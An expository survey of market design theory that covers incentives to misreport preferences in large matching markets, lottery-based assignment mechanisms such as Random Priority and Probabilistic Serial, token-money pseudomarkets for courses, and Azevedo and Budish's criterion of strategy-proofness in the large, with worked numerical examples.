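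Full support, which here means that every combination of preferences and scores occurs among the students, rules this out. If two different sets of cutoffs cleared such a market, known results on stable matchings imply that they could be chosen so that one was at least as high as the other at every school, and that each school would fill the same number of seats under both. Consider the group of schools where the two sets differ. If their cutoffs fell from the higher level to the lower, no student already at one of them would leave this group of schools. But with full support, some students want one of these schools and meet only its lower cutoff, so the group would have to gain students, which is impossible if it fills the same number of seats.

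To see the effect in the example, suppose the two clumps make up 80 per cent of students and the scores of the other 20 per cent are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at both schools, with preferences equally divided. There are seats for 95 per cent of students, split equally between the two schools. If both cutoffs are p, only students in the spread-out group who score below p at both schools get no seat. They make up 0.2p² of all students, which must equal 0.05, so p = 0.5.

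In *The College Admissions Problem With a Continuum of Students*, an earlier version of their work, Azevedo and Leshno (2011) also prove that the stable matching is typically unique even without full support. This matching generally varies continuously with the economy, and all the stable matchings of large finite markets that resemble the continuum are close to it. An individual student therefore gains very little from lying, even if the schools make the offers. This argument does not cover a school that fills half the seats, because it remains large however many students there are.

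Continuous outcomes can still change abruptly. If the example has seats for 98 per cent of students instead of 95, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 to about 0.32, and all the students in the clumps, who make up 80 per cent of the total, move from their second choice to their first. With only 2 per cent of students spread out, adding seats for less than 0.2 per cent of students could have the same effect. A little diversity is enough for the theorem, but the amount of diversity affects how large a market must be before one report stops mattering.

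### Markets without short lists

The theorems about rejection chains assume preference lists short enough to leave many positions empty. When equal numbers of doctors and single-position hospitals all rank everyone on the other side, every position is filled. If a hospital then rejects its doctor, its own position is the only opening, so the chain of rejections tends to return to that hospital. This explains why so many participants could gain by misreporting in Roth and Peranson's simulations of large markets with complete lists.

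Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, show that outcomes in a balanced market change sharply when one side gains a single participant. With 1,000 doctors, 1,000 hospitals and random preferences, the proposing side gets roughly its 7th choice on average and the other side its 145th. If one hospital is added, the doctors get about their 7th choice and the hospitals about their 145th in every stable matching, whichever side proposes. Almost everyone then has only one stable partner, even though only one hospital goes unfilled.

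The extra hospital gives chains another place to end. Suppose that a hospital matched with its 145th choice rejects him in the hope of getting a better doctor. Each application in the resulting chain is about equally likely to reach this hospital or the empty one. The empty hospital accepts anybody, but a doctor's application helps the hospital that lied only if he is one of the 144 it prefers. As a rough estimate, the lie succeeds about one time in eight, or one time in fifty with ten extra hospitals. With only one extra hospital, the chance falls slowly as the market grows, and the same estimate still gives about 7 in 100 with a million doctors.

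The auction with exactly as many high bidders as units is fragile in the same way. In a similar market that Ashlagi and colleagues describe, a single extra seller brings the price down to 0.

They do not think that random short lists explain the success of real clearinghouses. Such lists leave so many participants unmatched that people should want to list more partners, unless being unmatched is attractive. But the effect they describe depends on fairly long lists. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, find that the side with fewer participants gains a large advantage only if participants have more than about (log n)² possible partners each. In a market of 20,000 that is nearly 100, while a typical American doctor lists about 15.

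Lee (2016), in *Incentive Compatibility of Large Centralized Matching Markets*, objects to the short-list assumption for another reason. In 2015 about half the doctors who matched to a residency got their first choice, and more than 85 per cent got one of their first four. Doctors presumably interview where they think they have a chance, so their lists already reflect a judgement about what they can get. Only 4.3 per cent of positions stayed empty that year, and far more would have if doctors' true preferences had been both short and similar.

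### Common and individual tastes

In Lee's model, everyone ranks everyone on the other side and the two sides are equal in size, but utilities measure how much a better partner is worth. A hospital's utility from hiring a doctor combines a quality that all hospitals value, such as her exam results, with the hospital's individual taste for her. Doctors evaluate hospitals in the same way. In one version, a hospital's utility is λ times the common part plus 1 − λ times the individual part, with both parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

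Most participants in this market may have several stable partners, but they are nearly indifferent between them. In any stable matching of a large market, most hospitals get a doctor whose common quality corresponds to their own standing and whom they also like almost as much as possible. If many hospitals of similar standing did noticeably worse, a similar number of doctors would too. A thousand of each would form a million possible pairs, and in some of those pairs the hospital and doctor would almost certainly prefer each other to their current partners, which would make the matching unstable.

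When each hospital has one position, a participant can gain at most the difference between their best and worst stable partners by lying. Most participants therefore have little to gain. Lee finds an approximate equilibrium in which most, though not necessarily all, report honestly. In simulations with 26,000 participants, the largest expected gain is 0.0034 when λ is 1/4, 0.0013 when it is 1/2 and 0.0004 when it is 3/4. For hospitals that hire up to eight doctors, Lee considers only misreports that shorten preference lists or hide positions, and the gain stays below 0.014.

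Whether the gain from misreporting vanishes depends on how one measures utility. Peter Coles and Ran Shorrer measure it by the partner's rank, so moving from 145th to 7th choice raises utility by 138. With this measure, they find that the receiving side can still gain from misreporting in large balanced markets with complete lists. In Lee's model, the same improvement might raise utility by only about 0.14 in a market of a thousand, and by less in a larger one.

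In Lee's simulations, the gain from lying falls as the common part of preferences becomes more important, so diverse preferences do not reduce the incentive to lie there. If all hospitals rank the doctors identically, the market has only one stable matching, in which the best doctor gets her favourite hospital, the next best gets her favourite among the rest, and so on. City could gain in the first example because it and Lake disagreed about Ana and Ben. Diversity does reduce the incentive in Kojima and Pathak's theorem, because it spreads doctors' applications over many hospitals, so a chain is unlikely to return to the hospital that started it.

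Similar preferences can make deferred acceptance inefficient for students even if they give nobody a reason to lie. In *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets* (Che and Tercieux, 2018), students have random priorities at each school. Deferred acceptance becomes nearly efficient for them as the market grows if their tastes are unrelated, but not if all students prefer every seat in a top tier to every seat in a lower one.

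Suppose 1,000 students compete for 500 top seats and 500 lower ones, with a separate random priority order for each seat. The 500 students who end up with lower seats first applied for every top seat, so each top seat received at least 501 applications. A student's chance of winning any particular top seat is therefore at most 1 in 501, and her chance of missing all of her 50 favourites is at least 90 per cent. This means that at least four out of five students who get a top seat get one outside their 50 favourites. Many of them could gain by swapping seats, even though they report honestly and the mechanism is strategy-proof for them.

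Che and Tercieux calculate from preference lists in New York City's 2009–10 high school match that about 5,200 of some 80,000 students could have had a better place without making any other student worse off. They propose a version of deferred acceptance that limits competition for seats. Students apply one at a time, and once any student has made a certain number of applications, all provisional assignments become final and the process continues with the remaining seats.

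This mechanism is no longer strategy-proof. A student who is about to reach the limit may do better by applying for a safer seat, since the seats that others hold are about to disappear. But only one student in each round is in that position, and in a large market each student is very unlikely to be the one. Honest reporting is therefore an approximate equilibrium.

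## Assigning objects without money: regular mechanisms and pseudomarkets, 2010 to 2025

The hospitals and schools in the previous section rank their applicants, but a university assigning dormitory rooms often has no reason to prefer one student to another. It also may not want to sell the rooms to the highest bidder. It can hold a lottery instead, though it must then decide how the students' preferences should affect their chances.

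### Two lotteries

Random Priority orders the participants at random, and each in turn takes her favourite of the remaining objects. Manea notes that universities widely use it to assign housing. Nobody can gain by lying, because a participant's report affects neither her place in the order nor what is left when her turn comes.

The lottery can still leave people with chances they would like to trade. Suppose Dora and Emil prefer a room in North Hall to one in South Hall, Farah and Gus prefer South to North, and each hall has one free room. With probability 1/12, Emil comes first and Dora second, so Dora gets South. Farah gets North with the same probability. If Dora traded her 1/12 chance of South for Farah's 1/12 chance of North, both would be better off. This example, which Che and Kojima (2010) adapt from Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial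 and Random Priority Mechanisms*, shows that Random Priority is not ordinally efficient. An assignment of chances is ordinally efficient if no other assignment gives every participant at least the same chance of getting one of her k favourite objects, for every k, and gives somebody a higher chance for some k.

In 2001, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed an ordinally efficient alternative called Probabilistic Serial. It treats each object as a stock of probability. From time 0 to time 1, each participant draws probability at speed 1 from her favourite among the objects that have not run out. Dora and Emil use up North by time 1/2, while Farah and Gus use up South. Each of the four then has a 1/2 chance of getting their favourite room and no chance of getting the other.

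The times at which the objects run out act as prices. If a participant takes them as given, she can do no better than draw from her favourite available object at every moment, and the mechanism does this for her when she reports honestly. She can therefore gain from misreporting only if it changes these times.

Suppose Farah and Gus now accept only South. If Dora is honest, she still gets North with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. If she claims to prefer South, three people use it up by time 1/3, when Emil has used only a third of North. Dora and Emil then share the rest of North, so she gets each room with probability 1/3. If North is worth 1 to her and South is worth v, lying changes her expected utility from 1/2 to (1 + v)/3, so she gains from lying if v is above 1/2.

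Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more participants and objects, no mechanism can be ordinally efficient, strategy-proof and symmetric all at once, where symmetric means that people who make the same report get the same chances. Even in small markets, however, the gain from lying under Probabilistic Serial is limited. *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Wang, Wei and Zhang, 2020) shows that with at least as many participants as objects, no lie raises a participant's utility above 1.5 times its honest level. According to *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014), when the same mechanism assigns four single objects to four participants, honesty is always best for a participant if and only if each object is worth at most half as much as the next better one, after the worst object's value is subtracted from both.

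### What more copies do

Suppose each hall has q free rooms instead of one, and there are q copies of each of the four students. If one of the Doras lies, she gets a room in South with probability q/(2q + 1) and in North with probability 1/(2q + 1).

| Rooms in each hall (q) | Chance of North after the lie | Chance of South after the lie | The lie pays if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
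| 5 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.999 |

The lie raises Dora's chance of getting any room by only 1/(4q + 2), and she exchanges almost all her chance of North for a chance of South. If South is worth 0.9 to her, she therefore has no reason to lie once each hall has five rooms.

*Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism* (Kojima and Manea, 2010) proves this for any fixed set of objects. Honesty becomes exactly optimal for a participant once every object has enough copies, and the number needed depends on her utilities but not on how many others participate or what they report. In the example, no number of rooms makes honesty exactly optimal for every value of v, since v can be arbitrarily close to 1, but Dora's gain from misreporting never exceeds 1/(4q + 2).

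Che and Kojima reach a similar conclusion by showing that the two lotteries become almost the same. Random Priority can work by giving each participant a random number between 0 and 1 and letting them choose in order, starting with the lowest number. In a large market, each object runs out at nearly the same number in every draw. A participant gets her favourite among the objects still available at her number, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Probabilistic Serial gives her nearly the same chances, with the clock in place of the random number.

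In the original example, where everybody would accept either room, the two mechanisms differ only in the chance of getting the less preferred room. That chance is zero under Probabilistic Serial, while under Random Priority it is about 8 per cent with one room in each hall, 3 per cent with ten and 1 per cent with a hundred. Che and Kojima prove that the chances under the two mechanisms converge in general when the set of objects is fixed and the number of copies of each tends to infinity, with the number of participants of each type growing in proportion. Random Priority is strategy-proof, so participants can gain little by lying under Probabilistic Serial once the chances are close.

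This does not mean Random Priority becomes exactly efficient. Manea proved in 2009 that, under certain assumptions about random preferences, the probability that its outcome is ordinally inefficient approaches 1 as the market grows. This is compatible with Che and Kojima's result, which concerns how much there is to exchange rather than whether any beneficial exchange of chances remains. Che and Kojima also cite Parag Pathak's comparison, based on the assignment of about 8,000 students in New York City, in which many students would get slightly better chances under Probabilistic Serial.

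### Regular mechanisms

Liu and Pycia explain why mechanisms as different as these two should agree. They consider a sequence of markets with a fixed set of objects and ever more participants, each of whom reports only a ranking and receives either one copy of one object or nothing. In a regular mechanism, as defined in the opening section, nobody's chances change by ε or more when fewer than δn other participants change their reports. The δ may depend on ε, but it must be the same for all market sizes, all lists and all participants. The definition limits how much a small group can affect other people's chances, but not how much a participant's own report can affect hers.

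Liu and Pycia prove that Random Priority is regular if, in all large enough markets, each object has enough copies for at least a fixed share η of the participants. They compare two lists of reports that differ for εn of the n participants, where ε is smaller than η, and consider a participant whose own report is the same in both.

1. Fix the random order. If one person takes a North room instead of a South room, North has one room fewer left and South has one more. Somebody who later finds North full may take a room elsewhere, which moves the shortage to another hall but does not increase it. With εn changed reports, the total shortage is never more than εn copies. The changes can therefore affect our participant only if she takes one of the last εn copies of some object under one of the two lists.
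2. This is unlikely. In a random order, people take copies of an object at a roughly steady pace, or faster once other objects run out. The probability that her turn comes just as the last εn of at least ηn copies are going is at most about ε/(η − ε).
3. With m objects and two lists, her chance of any object changes by at most about 2mε/(η − ε), which tends to zero with ε.

For example, if there are five objects, each with enough copies for at least a tenth of the participants, one person among 10,000 can change another's chances by at most about one percentage point.

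The condition on copies rules out the earlier example, in which only two participants want an object with a single copy. The second step of the argument fails there because the only copy is also the last one.

Regularity does not imply asymptotic strategy-proofness. Suppose each student names one hall, the university holds a lottery for each hall among those who named it, and the losers get nothing. Two halls, North and South, each have rooms for 20 per cent of the students, but 80 per cent name North and 20 per cent name South. The mechanism is regular because a few changed reports hardly alter anyone else's odds. But a student who values North at 1 and South at 0.9 has an expected utility of 0.25 if she truthfully names North and almost 0.9 if she names South. Adding students and rooms in proportion does not reduce this gain. The Boston mechanism, a school assignment method discussed in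 a later section, has a similar first round.

### Replacing a list of reports with a more diverse one

Liu and Pycia carry out their main arguments for sequences of markets with full support, in which at least a fixed share of participants hold each possible ranking once the market is large enough. They then use regularity to extend the conclusions to all other lists of reports.

Suppose 10,000 students all submit the same ranking of three halls, and we change 500 of their reports so that each of the other five possible rankings appears 100 times. The new list is diverse but differs from the original in only 5 per cent of the reports. If the mechanism is regular and 5 per cent is a small enough change, the other 9,500 students have nearly the same chances of getting each hall under both lists. Any result about those chances that holds for the diverse list must then nearly hold for the original.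 Changing a smaller share of the reports in a larger market gives a more precise result.

This substitution allows Liu and Pycia to state their equivalence theorem for all lists of reports. If two regular mechanisms are symmetric, asymptotically efficient and asymptotically strategy-proof, then the largest difference between the chances they give any participant of getting any object, under any list of reports, tends to zero as the market grows. Asymptotic efficiency means that participants could benefit only from exchanging chances that shrink to zero as the market grows, and that hardly any copies of an object go unused while someone would rather have them.

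The proof first shows that nobody envies anybody else by much. If Dora much preferred Farah's chances to her own, she could submit Farah's ranking. Symmetry would then give them the same chances, and regularity ensures that Farah's chances barely change when only Dora's report does. Dora would gain from the lie, which asymptotic strategy-proofness rules out. Of the two sources of gain described in the opening section, regularity removes most of the gain from moving the aggregate, but a separate assumption is needed to remove the gain that remains when the aggregate is fixed.

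Efficiency and the absence of envy then determine every student's chances. Suppose one student ranks South, North and East in that order and has some chance of North, while another ranks North, South and East. Since they have the same two favourites and neither envies the other, they have the same total chance of getting one of these two. The second student can have no chance of South, because otherwise she could trade it for some of the first student's chance of North and both would gain. Her chance of North therefore equals the first student's combined chance of North and South. Everyone else who ranks North first must have the same chance of North as she does, or there would be envy. This chance equals the time at which North runs out under Probabilistic Serial, and similar comparisons determine all the other chances. The argument needs diverse preferences because each comparison requires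 a student with a particular ranking.

Random Priority satisfies the theorem's conditions if the number of copies grows with the market. So does any regular mechanism that randomly assigns participants to the roles in a deterministic, efficient and strategy-proof procedure. To do better than these mechanisms in a large market using rankings alone, a designer has to give up one of the conditions.

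Liu and Pycia add that regularity is not needed when the list of reports is diverse, and that nearly all possible lists in a large market are diverse. But this count weights every possible list equally, whereas real preferences cluster. If hardly anyone ranks the most remote hall first, the theorem still requires regularity. Pycia and Peter Troyan give another argument for Random Priority in a 2026 paper, where they find that it is the only mechanism that is simple, efficient and fair, as they define these terms.

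### Buying chances with token money

Rankings don't show how strongly somebody prefers one object to another. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a mechanism, now known as a pseudomarket, that uses this information. Participants report their utilities and receive budgets of token money that is valid only in the mechanism. The mechanism finds prices at which supply equals demand, and gives each participant the lottery with the highest expected utility, according to her report, among those she can afford.

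He, Miralles and colleagues (2018), in *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities*, study a pseudomarket in which some participants have priority for certain objects. One of their examples, with four students and four single rooms, also works without priorities.

| Student | Utility from rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Expected utility, Probabilistic Serial | Expected utility, pseudomarket |
|---|---|---|---|
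| Dora | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Emil | 1, 0.9, 0.01, 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Farah | 1, 0.01, 0.9, 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Gus | 1, 0.01, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Dora and Emil have the same ranking, so a symmetric mechanism that uses only rankings has to give them the same chances. In the pseudomarket, each student has one token, and the rooms cost 2, 1, 1 and 0 tokens. Dora and Gus each buy a 50% chance of room 1 and otherwise take room 4. Emil buys room 2 for certain, and Farah buys room 3. All four are better off than under Probabilistic Serial. This advantage remains when copies of the students and rooms are added, because every ranking-based mechanism that meets the conditions of Liu and Pycia's theorem then gives nearly the same chances as Probabilistic Serial.

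A price-taker has no reason to lie in a pseudomarket, just as under the Walrasian mechanism. In a finite market, however, a participant may influence prices, and Hylland and Zeckhauser gave an example in which someone gains by lying. They conjectured that the gain vanishes in large markets. Yinghua He and colleagues prove this under conditions similar to those of the 1976 theorem on exchange.

The conditions concern the distribution of utilities in the market. Two distributions are close if almost everybody in one has a counterpart in the other with almost the same utilities. He and colleagues call a distribution regular if, for all distributions close to it, there is the same finite number of market-clearing price lists, all different, and each list changes continuously with the distribution. (This is the sense of "regular" used for exchange economies, and it describes the market rather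 than the mechanism.)

They prove that there is a rule for choosing among market-clearing prices under which the most any participant can gain by misreporting tends to zero as an economy with a regular distribution is replicated, provided everyone else is honest. A single misreport moves each list of market-clearing prices only slightly, so the participant gains little as long as the rule does not switch to a different list.

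The gain also vanishes without replication for a participant who is present in every economy of a growing sequence, as long as the economies' utility distributions approach a regular one. Budgets may differ between participants if they do not depend on the reports, and there may be infinitely many types. Azevedo and Budish had shown that pseudomarkets are strategy-proof in the large only for equal budgets and a bounded number of types. But the theorem by He and colleagues does not establish asymptotic strategy-proofness, because it assumes that everyone else is honest and excludes fragile distributions.

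The price of an object depends on a participant's priority. Each object has a cutoff priority group, whose members pay an ordinary price for it. Participants with higher priority pay nothing, and those with lower priority face an infinite price. For example, a student with a sibling at a popular school may get a seat for free, while students without siblings spend tokens on the remaining seats.

### Course schedules

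Equal budgets can leave a course market without market-clearing prices, even if each student takes only one course. If two students with one token each want the last seat in a seminar, both buy it at any price up to 1 and neither buys it above 1. Eric Budish's 2011 mechanism, approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, gives students slightly different random budgets. If one student has 1.01 tokens and the other has 1, a price of 1.005 assigns the seat. When students choose whole schedules, exact market-clearing prices may still not exist, because two courses may be worth more together than apart. The mechanism therefore allows a small error in the number of seats it fills.

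Nearly equal budgets limit envy. Suppose schedules contain at most five courses and all budgets lie between 1 and 1.25 tokens. Each student's schedule then costs at most 1.25, and its most expensive course accounts for at least a fifth of the cost. Without that course the schedule costs at most 1, so every other student could have bought the remaining courses. A student who envies the full schedule therefore would not envy it without that course.

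Budish's mechanism is strategy-proof in the large. Two business schools, Wharton and Columbia, have used it, and a later section looks at Wharton's experience.

Undergraduate courses often reserve seats for older students or for students in the course's department. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (Kornbluth and Kushnir, 2024) adds such priorities to Budish's mechanism by using cutoff groups like those of He and colleagues. The extra prices could have made the market harder to clear, because Budish's bound on the number of misallocated seats grows with the number of prices. Kornbluth and Kushnir keep the original bound by representing each course's cutoff group and price with a single number. Their mechanism is also strategy-proof in the large.

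They estimate preferences from the schedules of 6,023 students at a private American university in spring 2018 and use them to simulate several mechanisms. The benchmark is a version of Random Priority in which older students choose first and departments reserve seats. Under the token mechanism, almost 500 fewer students envy someone who has no higher priority than they do in any course. Nobody's envy extends beyond a single course, whereas under the benchmark 3 per cent of students have envy that does. Among second- to fourth-year students, the share who prefer their schedule under the token mechanism is 5 to 9 percentage points larger than the share who prefer their benchmark schedule, but slightly more first-year students prefer the benchmark. Because the simulation uses estimated preferences, it does not test whether students would report honestly.

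### Random budgets and a random grid

In Budish's mechanism, each draw of the budgets has its own prices. If each person wants only one object, the mechanism works like Random Priority, with the person who has the largest budget choosing first, and it wastes chances in the same way. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, instead set a single list of prices at which average demand equals supply, before drawing the budgets.

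For example, suppose Dora and Emil both prefer North to South, and each has a budget of 1 or 2 tokens with equal probability. The mechanism coordinates the draws so that exactly one of them has two tokens. At prices of 2 for North and 1 for South, that person gets North and the other gets South, so each gets each room half the time. When people receive bundles, such as several courses each, the coordination may be imperfect and a course may go over capacity, but by at most the size of the largest bundle minus one. If nobody takes more than six courses, holding back five seats in each course keeps them all within capacity.

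Random budgets also provide continuity. They smooth demand as differences in wealth did in the earlier section on continuum economies, except that here the designer creates the differences by lottery. Nguyen and colleagues prove that market-clearing prices always exist if everyone's budget has a continuous distribution. Probabilistic Serial is the special case in which budgets are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the first example of this section, North and South are each priced at 1/2, so everyone's budget covers her favourite room half the time.

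If everyone's budget has the same distribution, nobody envies anyone else's chances, and the simplest version of this mechanism is strategy-proof in the large. Nguyen and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, because asymptotic strategy-proofness still allows each participant a small gain from lying, and if many people lie, the outcome may differ a lot from the honest one. They call a mechanism uniformly strategy-proof if, in a large enough market and for any list of preferences, honesty is exactly optimal for all participants at once with probability close to 1. The probability comes from the mechanism's own random choices.

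Their second mechanism achieves this by rounding the number of participants who report each type.

1. The mechanism chooses a grid of numbers with a random starting point. If the spacing is 1,000, the grid might consist of 0, 370, 1,370, 2,370 and so on.
2. It rounds the number of participants of each type up to the next number on the grid. If 1,600 people report a type, it calculates prices as if there were 2,370.
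3. Each participant receives her favourite bundle at these prices, given her random budget.

Changing one report from one type to another changes two of the counts by one each. With 1,599 or 1,601 people, the rounded number would still be 2,370, so the prices would stay the same. A participant can influence prices only if some count lies on or next to a grid number. Otherwise, honesty is exactly optimal for everyone. With τ possible types and a grid spacing of τ√n, the probability that some count lies this close is at most 3/√n, which is 3 per cent with 10,000 participants and 0.3 per cent with a million. This bound holds for every list of reports because the grid's starting point is random and no list can be close to all possible grids.

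The rounding adds imaginary participants, who make objects look scarcer than they are, so some real copies may go unused. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this loss vanishes as the market grows, but the market may have to be very large before the loss is small. For the grid spacing to be smaller than the average number of people per type, n has to exceed τ⁴. That requires about 1,300 participants with three objects, which have six possible rankings, and about 207 million with five objects, which have 120. Course schedules allow far more rankings than that. The bound on influence does not depend on the number of types, so at a real university the mechanism could give students a strong reason to be honest even if enrollment is far too small for the theorem to guarantee that it fills the courses well.

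Another approach is exactly strategy-proof in a market of any finite size. In the mechanism proposed in Tadashi Hashimoto's *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets*, participants take turns in a random order, and each chooses their best bundle subject to a budget. Under certain conditions, this can approximate any feasible mechanism that is strategy-proof in an infinitely large market. In a large finite market, everybody's payoff is very likely to be close to what it would be in the infinite one.

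## One criterion for all large markets, 2011 to 2019

The earlier theorems measure the incentive to lie in different ways, and each proof depends on the details of one kind of market, so a designer with a new mechanism would have to start again. In *Strategyproofness in the Large as a Desideratum for Market Design*, Azevedo and Budish (2011) proposed a single criterion for all large markets, strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L). The final version appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2019 as *Strategy-proofness in the Large*.

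### The definition

The model has a fixed, finite list of types and an anonymous mechanism for every market size n. Suppose a participant reports t, and each of the other n − 1 reports is an independent draw from a distribution m. What she can expect is a lottery over outcomes:

φⁿ(t, m) = the sum, over all possible lists of the others' reports, of the probability of the list under m times the outcome she gets from it by reporting t.

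This is the interim allocation function, and φ^∞(t, m) is its limit as n grows. (Some mechanisms have no limit, such as an auction that charges a uniform price when n is even and makes winners pay their own bids when n is odd.) Write u_t for the utility of type t on a scale from 0 to 1. A mechanism is SP-L if

u_t[φ^∞(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φ^∞(t′, m)]

for all types t and t′ and every distribution m with full support. In finite markets, this means that for every such m and every ε > 0 there is a market size n₀ beyond which no lie raises anyone's expected utility by more than ε.

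Here n₀ may depend on m, and the gain is an average over the others' reports. Asymptotic strategy-proofness is more demanding because it requires one n₀ that works for every list of reports. Any mechanism in this model with that property is therefore also SP-L, but many SP-L mechanisms lack it.

Approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility is less demanding than SP-L. It requires honesty to be nearly optimal against only one distribution, which everyone knows to be the true one. For example, a seller might run a pay-as-bid auction with half as many units as bidders and offer to bid on everybody's behalf. The seller believes that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the seller bids about 0.5 for anybody who reports a value well above 0.5, and slightly less than the reported value for lower reports. If the seller is right, honesty is nearly optimal in a large auction. But if the others'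 reports are lower than the seller expected and the cutoff is 0.3, an honest bidder with value 0.8 still pays about 0.5. She could have reported 0.35, won almost certainly and paid about 0.35, so the mechanism is not SP-L.

Under an SP-L mechanism, a participant doesn't need to know m. Nor does m have to be the distribution of true preferences, so the other participants may lie systematically or misunderstand the rules. Reporting truthfully is still nearly optimal for her in a large market, as long as the others' reports behave like independent draws.

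### Why the reports must be random and have full support

Azevedo and Budish take the limit over random reports because replicating a market can preserve a coincidence that random draws would almost certainly break. They illustrate this with coin tosses. The probability of getting exactly 500,000 heads in a million tosses of a fair coin is less than one in a thousand, but 500,000 copies of one head and one tail always contain exactly that many.

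Some randomness can remain in the limit. Suppose bids and prices in a uniform-price auction move in steps of $1, and expected demand at $10 exactly equals supply. In a large auction, actual demand is about equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below supply, so the limiting price is $10 or $9 with equal probability. A price-taker in this model faces a lottery over prices, and her own report doesn't change the odds.

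Random draws would not help if all the other participants were certain to make the same report. In the opening section's auction with two units per bidder, where everybody offers $100 apiece for two, asking for one always brings the price down to zero. Full support rules this case out because each bidder must have some chance of wanting only one unit. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent. If at least one of the others wants only one unit, demand falls short of supply and the price is zero whatever our bidder reports. Her lie matters only if all the others want two units, which has a probability of about 37 per cent with 100 others and about 4 in 100,000 with 1,000.

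### From the absence of envy to honesty

The inequality that defines SP-L compares what honest participants of type t get with what people who report t′ get under the same distribution of reports. SP-L therefore means that nobody envies anybody else's prospects in the limit. Azevedo and Budish use this observation to prove that every envy-free mechanism in their model is SP-L, so a designer can show that a mechanism is SP-L by checking that it is envy-free, without calculating any limit.

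The proof in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”* (Azevedo and Budish 2018) starts by dividing the gain as in the opening section. With the aggregate held fixed, a participant who reports t′ gets the same prospects as everyone else who reports t′. Since the mechanism is envy-free, she doesn't prefer those prospects to the ones she gets by reporting truthfully. The comparison requires someone to report t′, and for any type with positive probability, the chance that nobody does falls exponentially as the market grows.

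It remains to bound what she can gain by moving the aggregate. Let F be a possible empirical distribution, with F(t) the share of participants who report t. Her lie changes the probability of F by the factor

[F(t′)/m(t′)] ÷ [F(t)/m(t)].

If the actual shares equal the expected ones, the factor is 1 and the lie does not change the probability of F. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, a typical deviation is 55 heads and 45 tails. Changing one toss from tails to heads makes this result 55/45, or 1.22, times as likely. With 10,000 tosses, a typical deviation is 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, and the factor is only 1.02. Typical deviations from the expected shares shrink like 1/√n, so the influence of one report does too. Since utility never exceeds 1, the gain from lying also vanishes.

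Azevedo and Budish's bound for envy-free mechanisms is C·n^(−1/2+ε), where ε can be any positive number and C depends on ε and the distribution m.

### When a lottery decides

Many mechanisms are not envy-free because they use a lottery to decide who goes first. After the draw, a student who loses the last room in North Hall may strongly envy the student who got it. Azevedo and Budish therefore use a weaker condition, envy-freeness but for tie-breaking. Each participant gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the condition requires that nobody envy a participant with a lower number after the draw. Random Priority satisfies this condition if students with higher numbers choose first, since each student could have taken anything left for those behind her.

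We can show that there is little envy before the draw by dividing the lottery numbers into K equal bands and comparing two types of student, Doras and Farahs. No Dora envies a Farah from a lower band. If the numbers of both types are spread evenly, we can match the Farahs in each band with the Doras in the band above. Only the Farahs in the top band, about 1/K of all Farahs, are left unmatched. On average, Doras therefore value the Farahs' outcomes at most slightly more than their own. Azevedo and Budish bound the difference by 3/K, which allows for some unevenness in the draw.

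Narrower bands give a better bound, but each band contains fewer people, so chance makes the numbers less even. In the proof, K can grow roughly as the fourth root of the number of people of the rarer type. This gives the slower rate C·n^(−1/4+ε) for mechanisms that are envy-free but for tie-breaking.

### What the rates mean

The table gives the leading powers of n, without constants or the small ε. For comparison, the last two columns show the most anyone can gain by moving the aggregate when there are only two types. This equals the probability of the most likely number of people of one type among the other participants.

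| Participants (n) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | Largest gain, both types 50% | Largest gain, types 1% and 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

With a hundred times as many participants, the bound for envy-free mechanisms falls to about a tenth of its size, and the bound for mechanisms with lotteries falls to about a third. The constant in these bounds is larger when a type is rare. If one of two types has a probability of 1 per cent, a market needs about 25 times as many participants for one report to have as little influence as when both types are equally common.

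The constant for lotteries is much worse. With 10,000 participants of each of two types, the inequalities in the proof still allow envy of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with a million of each, about 0.2. But these are only upper bounds. Under Random Priority, nobody gains by lying, however large or small the market is. A designer can thus use the theorem to conclude that the gain vanishes, but not to get a good estimate of the gain in a particular market.

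### Sorting the mechanisms

Azevedo and Budish classify well-known mechanisms that are not strategy-proof. Those in the table's middle column are "manipulable in the large", which means that a participant can still gain by lying in the large-market limit.

| Problem | Manipulable in the large | SP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions of many units | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price |
| One object each | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic Serial, Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudomarket |
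| Several objects each | Bidding points auction, Harvard Business School draft | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, pseudomarket for several objects |
| Two-sided matching | Priority matching | Deferred acceptance |
| Exchange | | Walrasian mechanism, double auctions |

Azevedo and Budish (2017) work through the cases in *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”*. The Boston mechanism, which many cities have used to assign school seats, first gives as many students as possible their first choice, then as many of the rest as possible their second choice, and so on. Suppose schools A and B each have seats for a sixth of the students, and two thirds of all students rank A first while the other third rank B first. Both schools fill up in the first round. A student who ranks A first gets into A with probability 1/4, and one who ranks B first gets into B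 with probability 1/2. Anyone who prefers A but values B at more than half as much therefore does better by ranking B first. A variant that lets students skip full schools has the same problem, because neither school has seats left by the second round.

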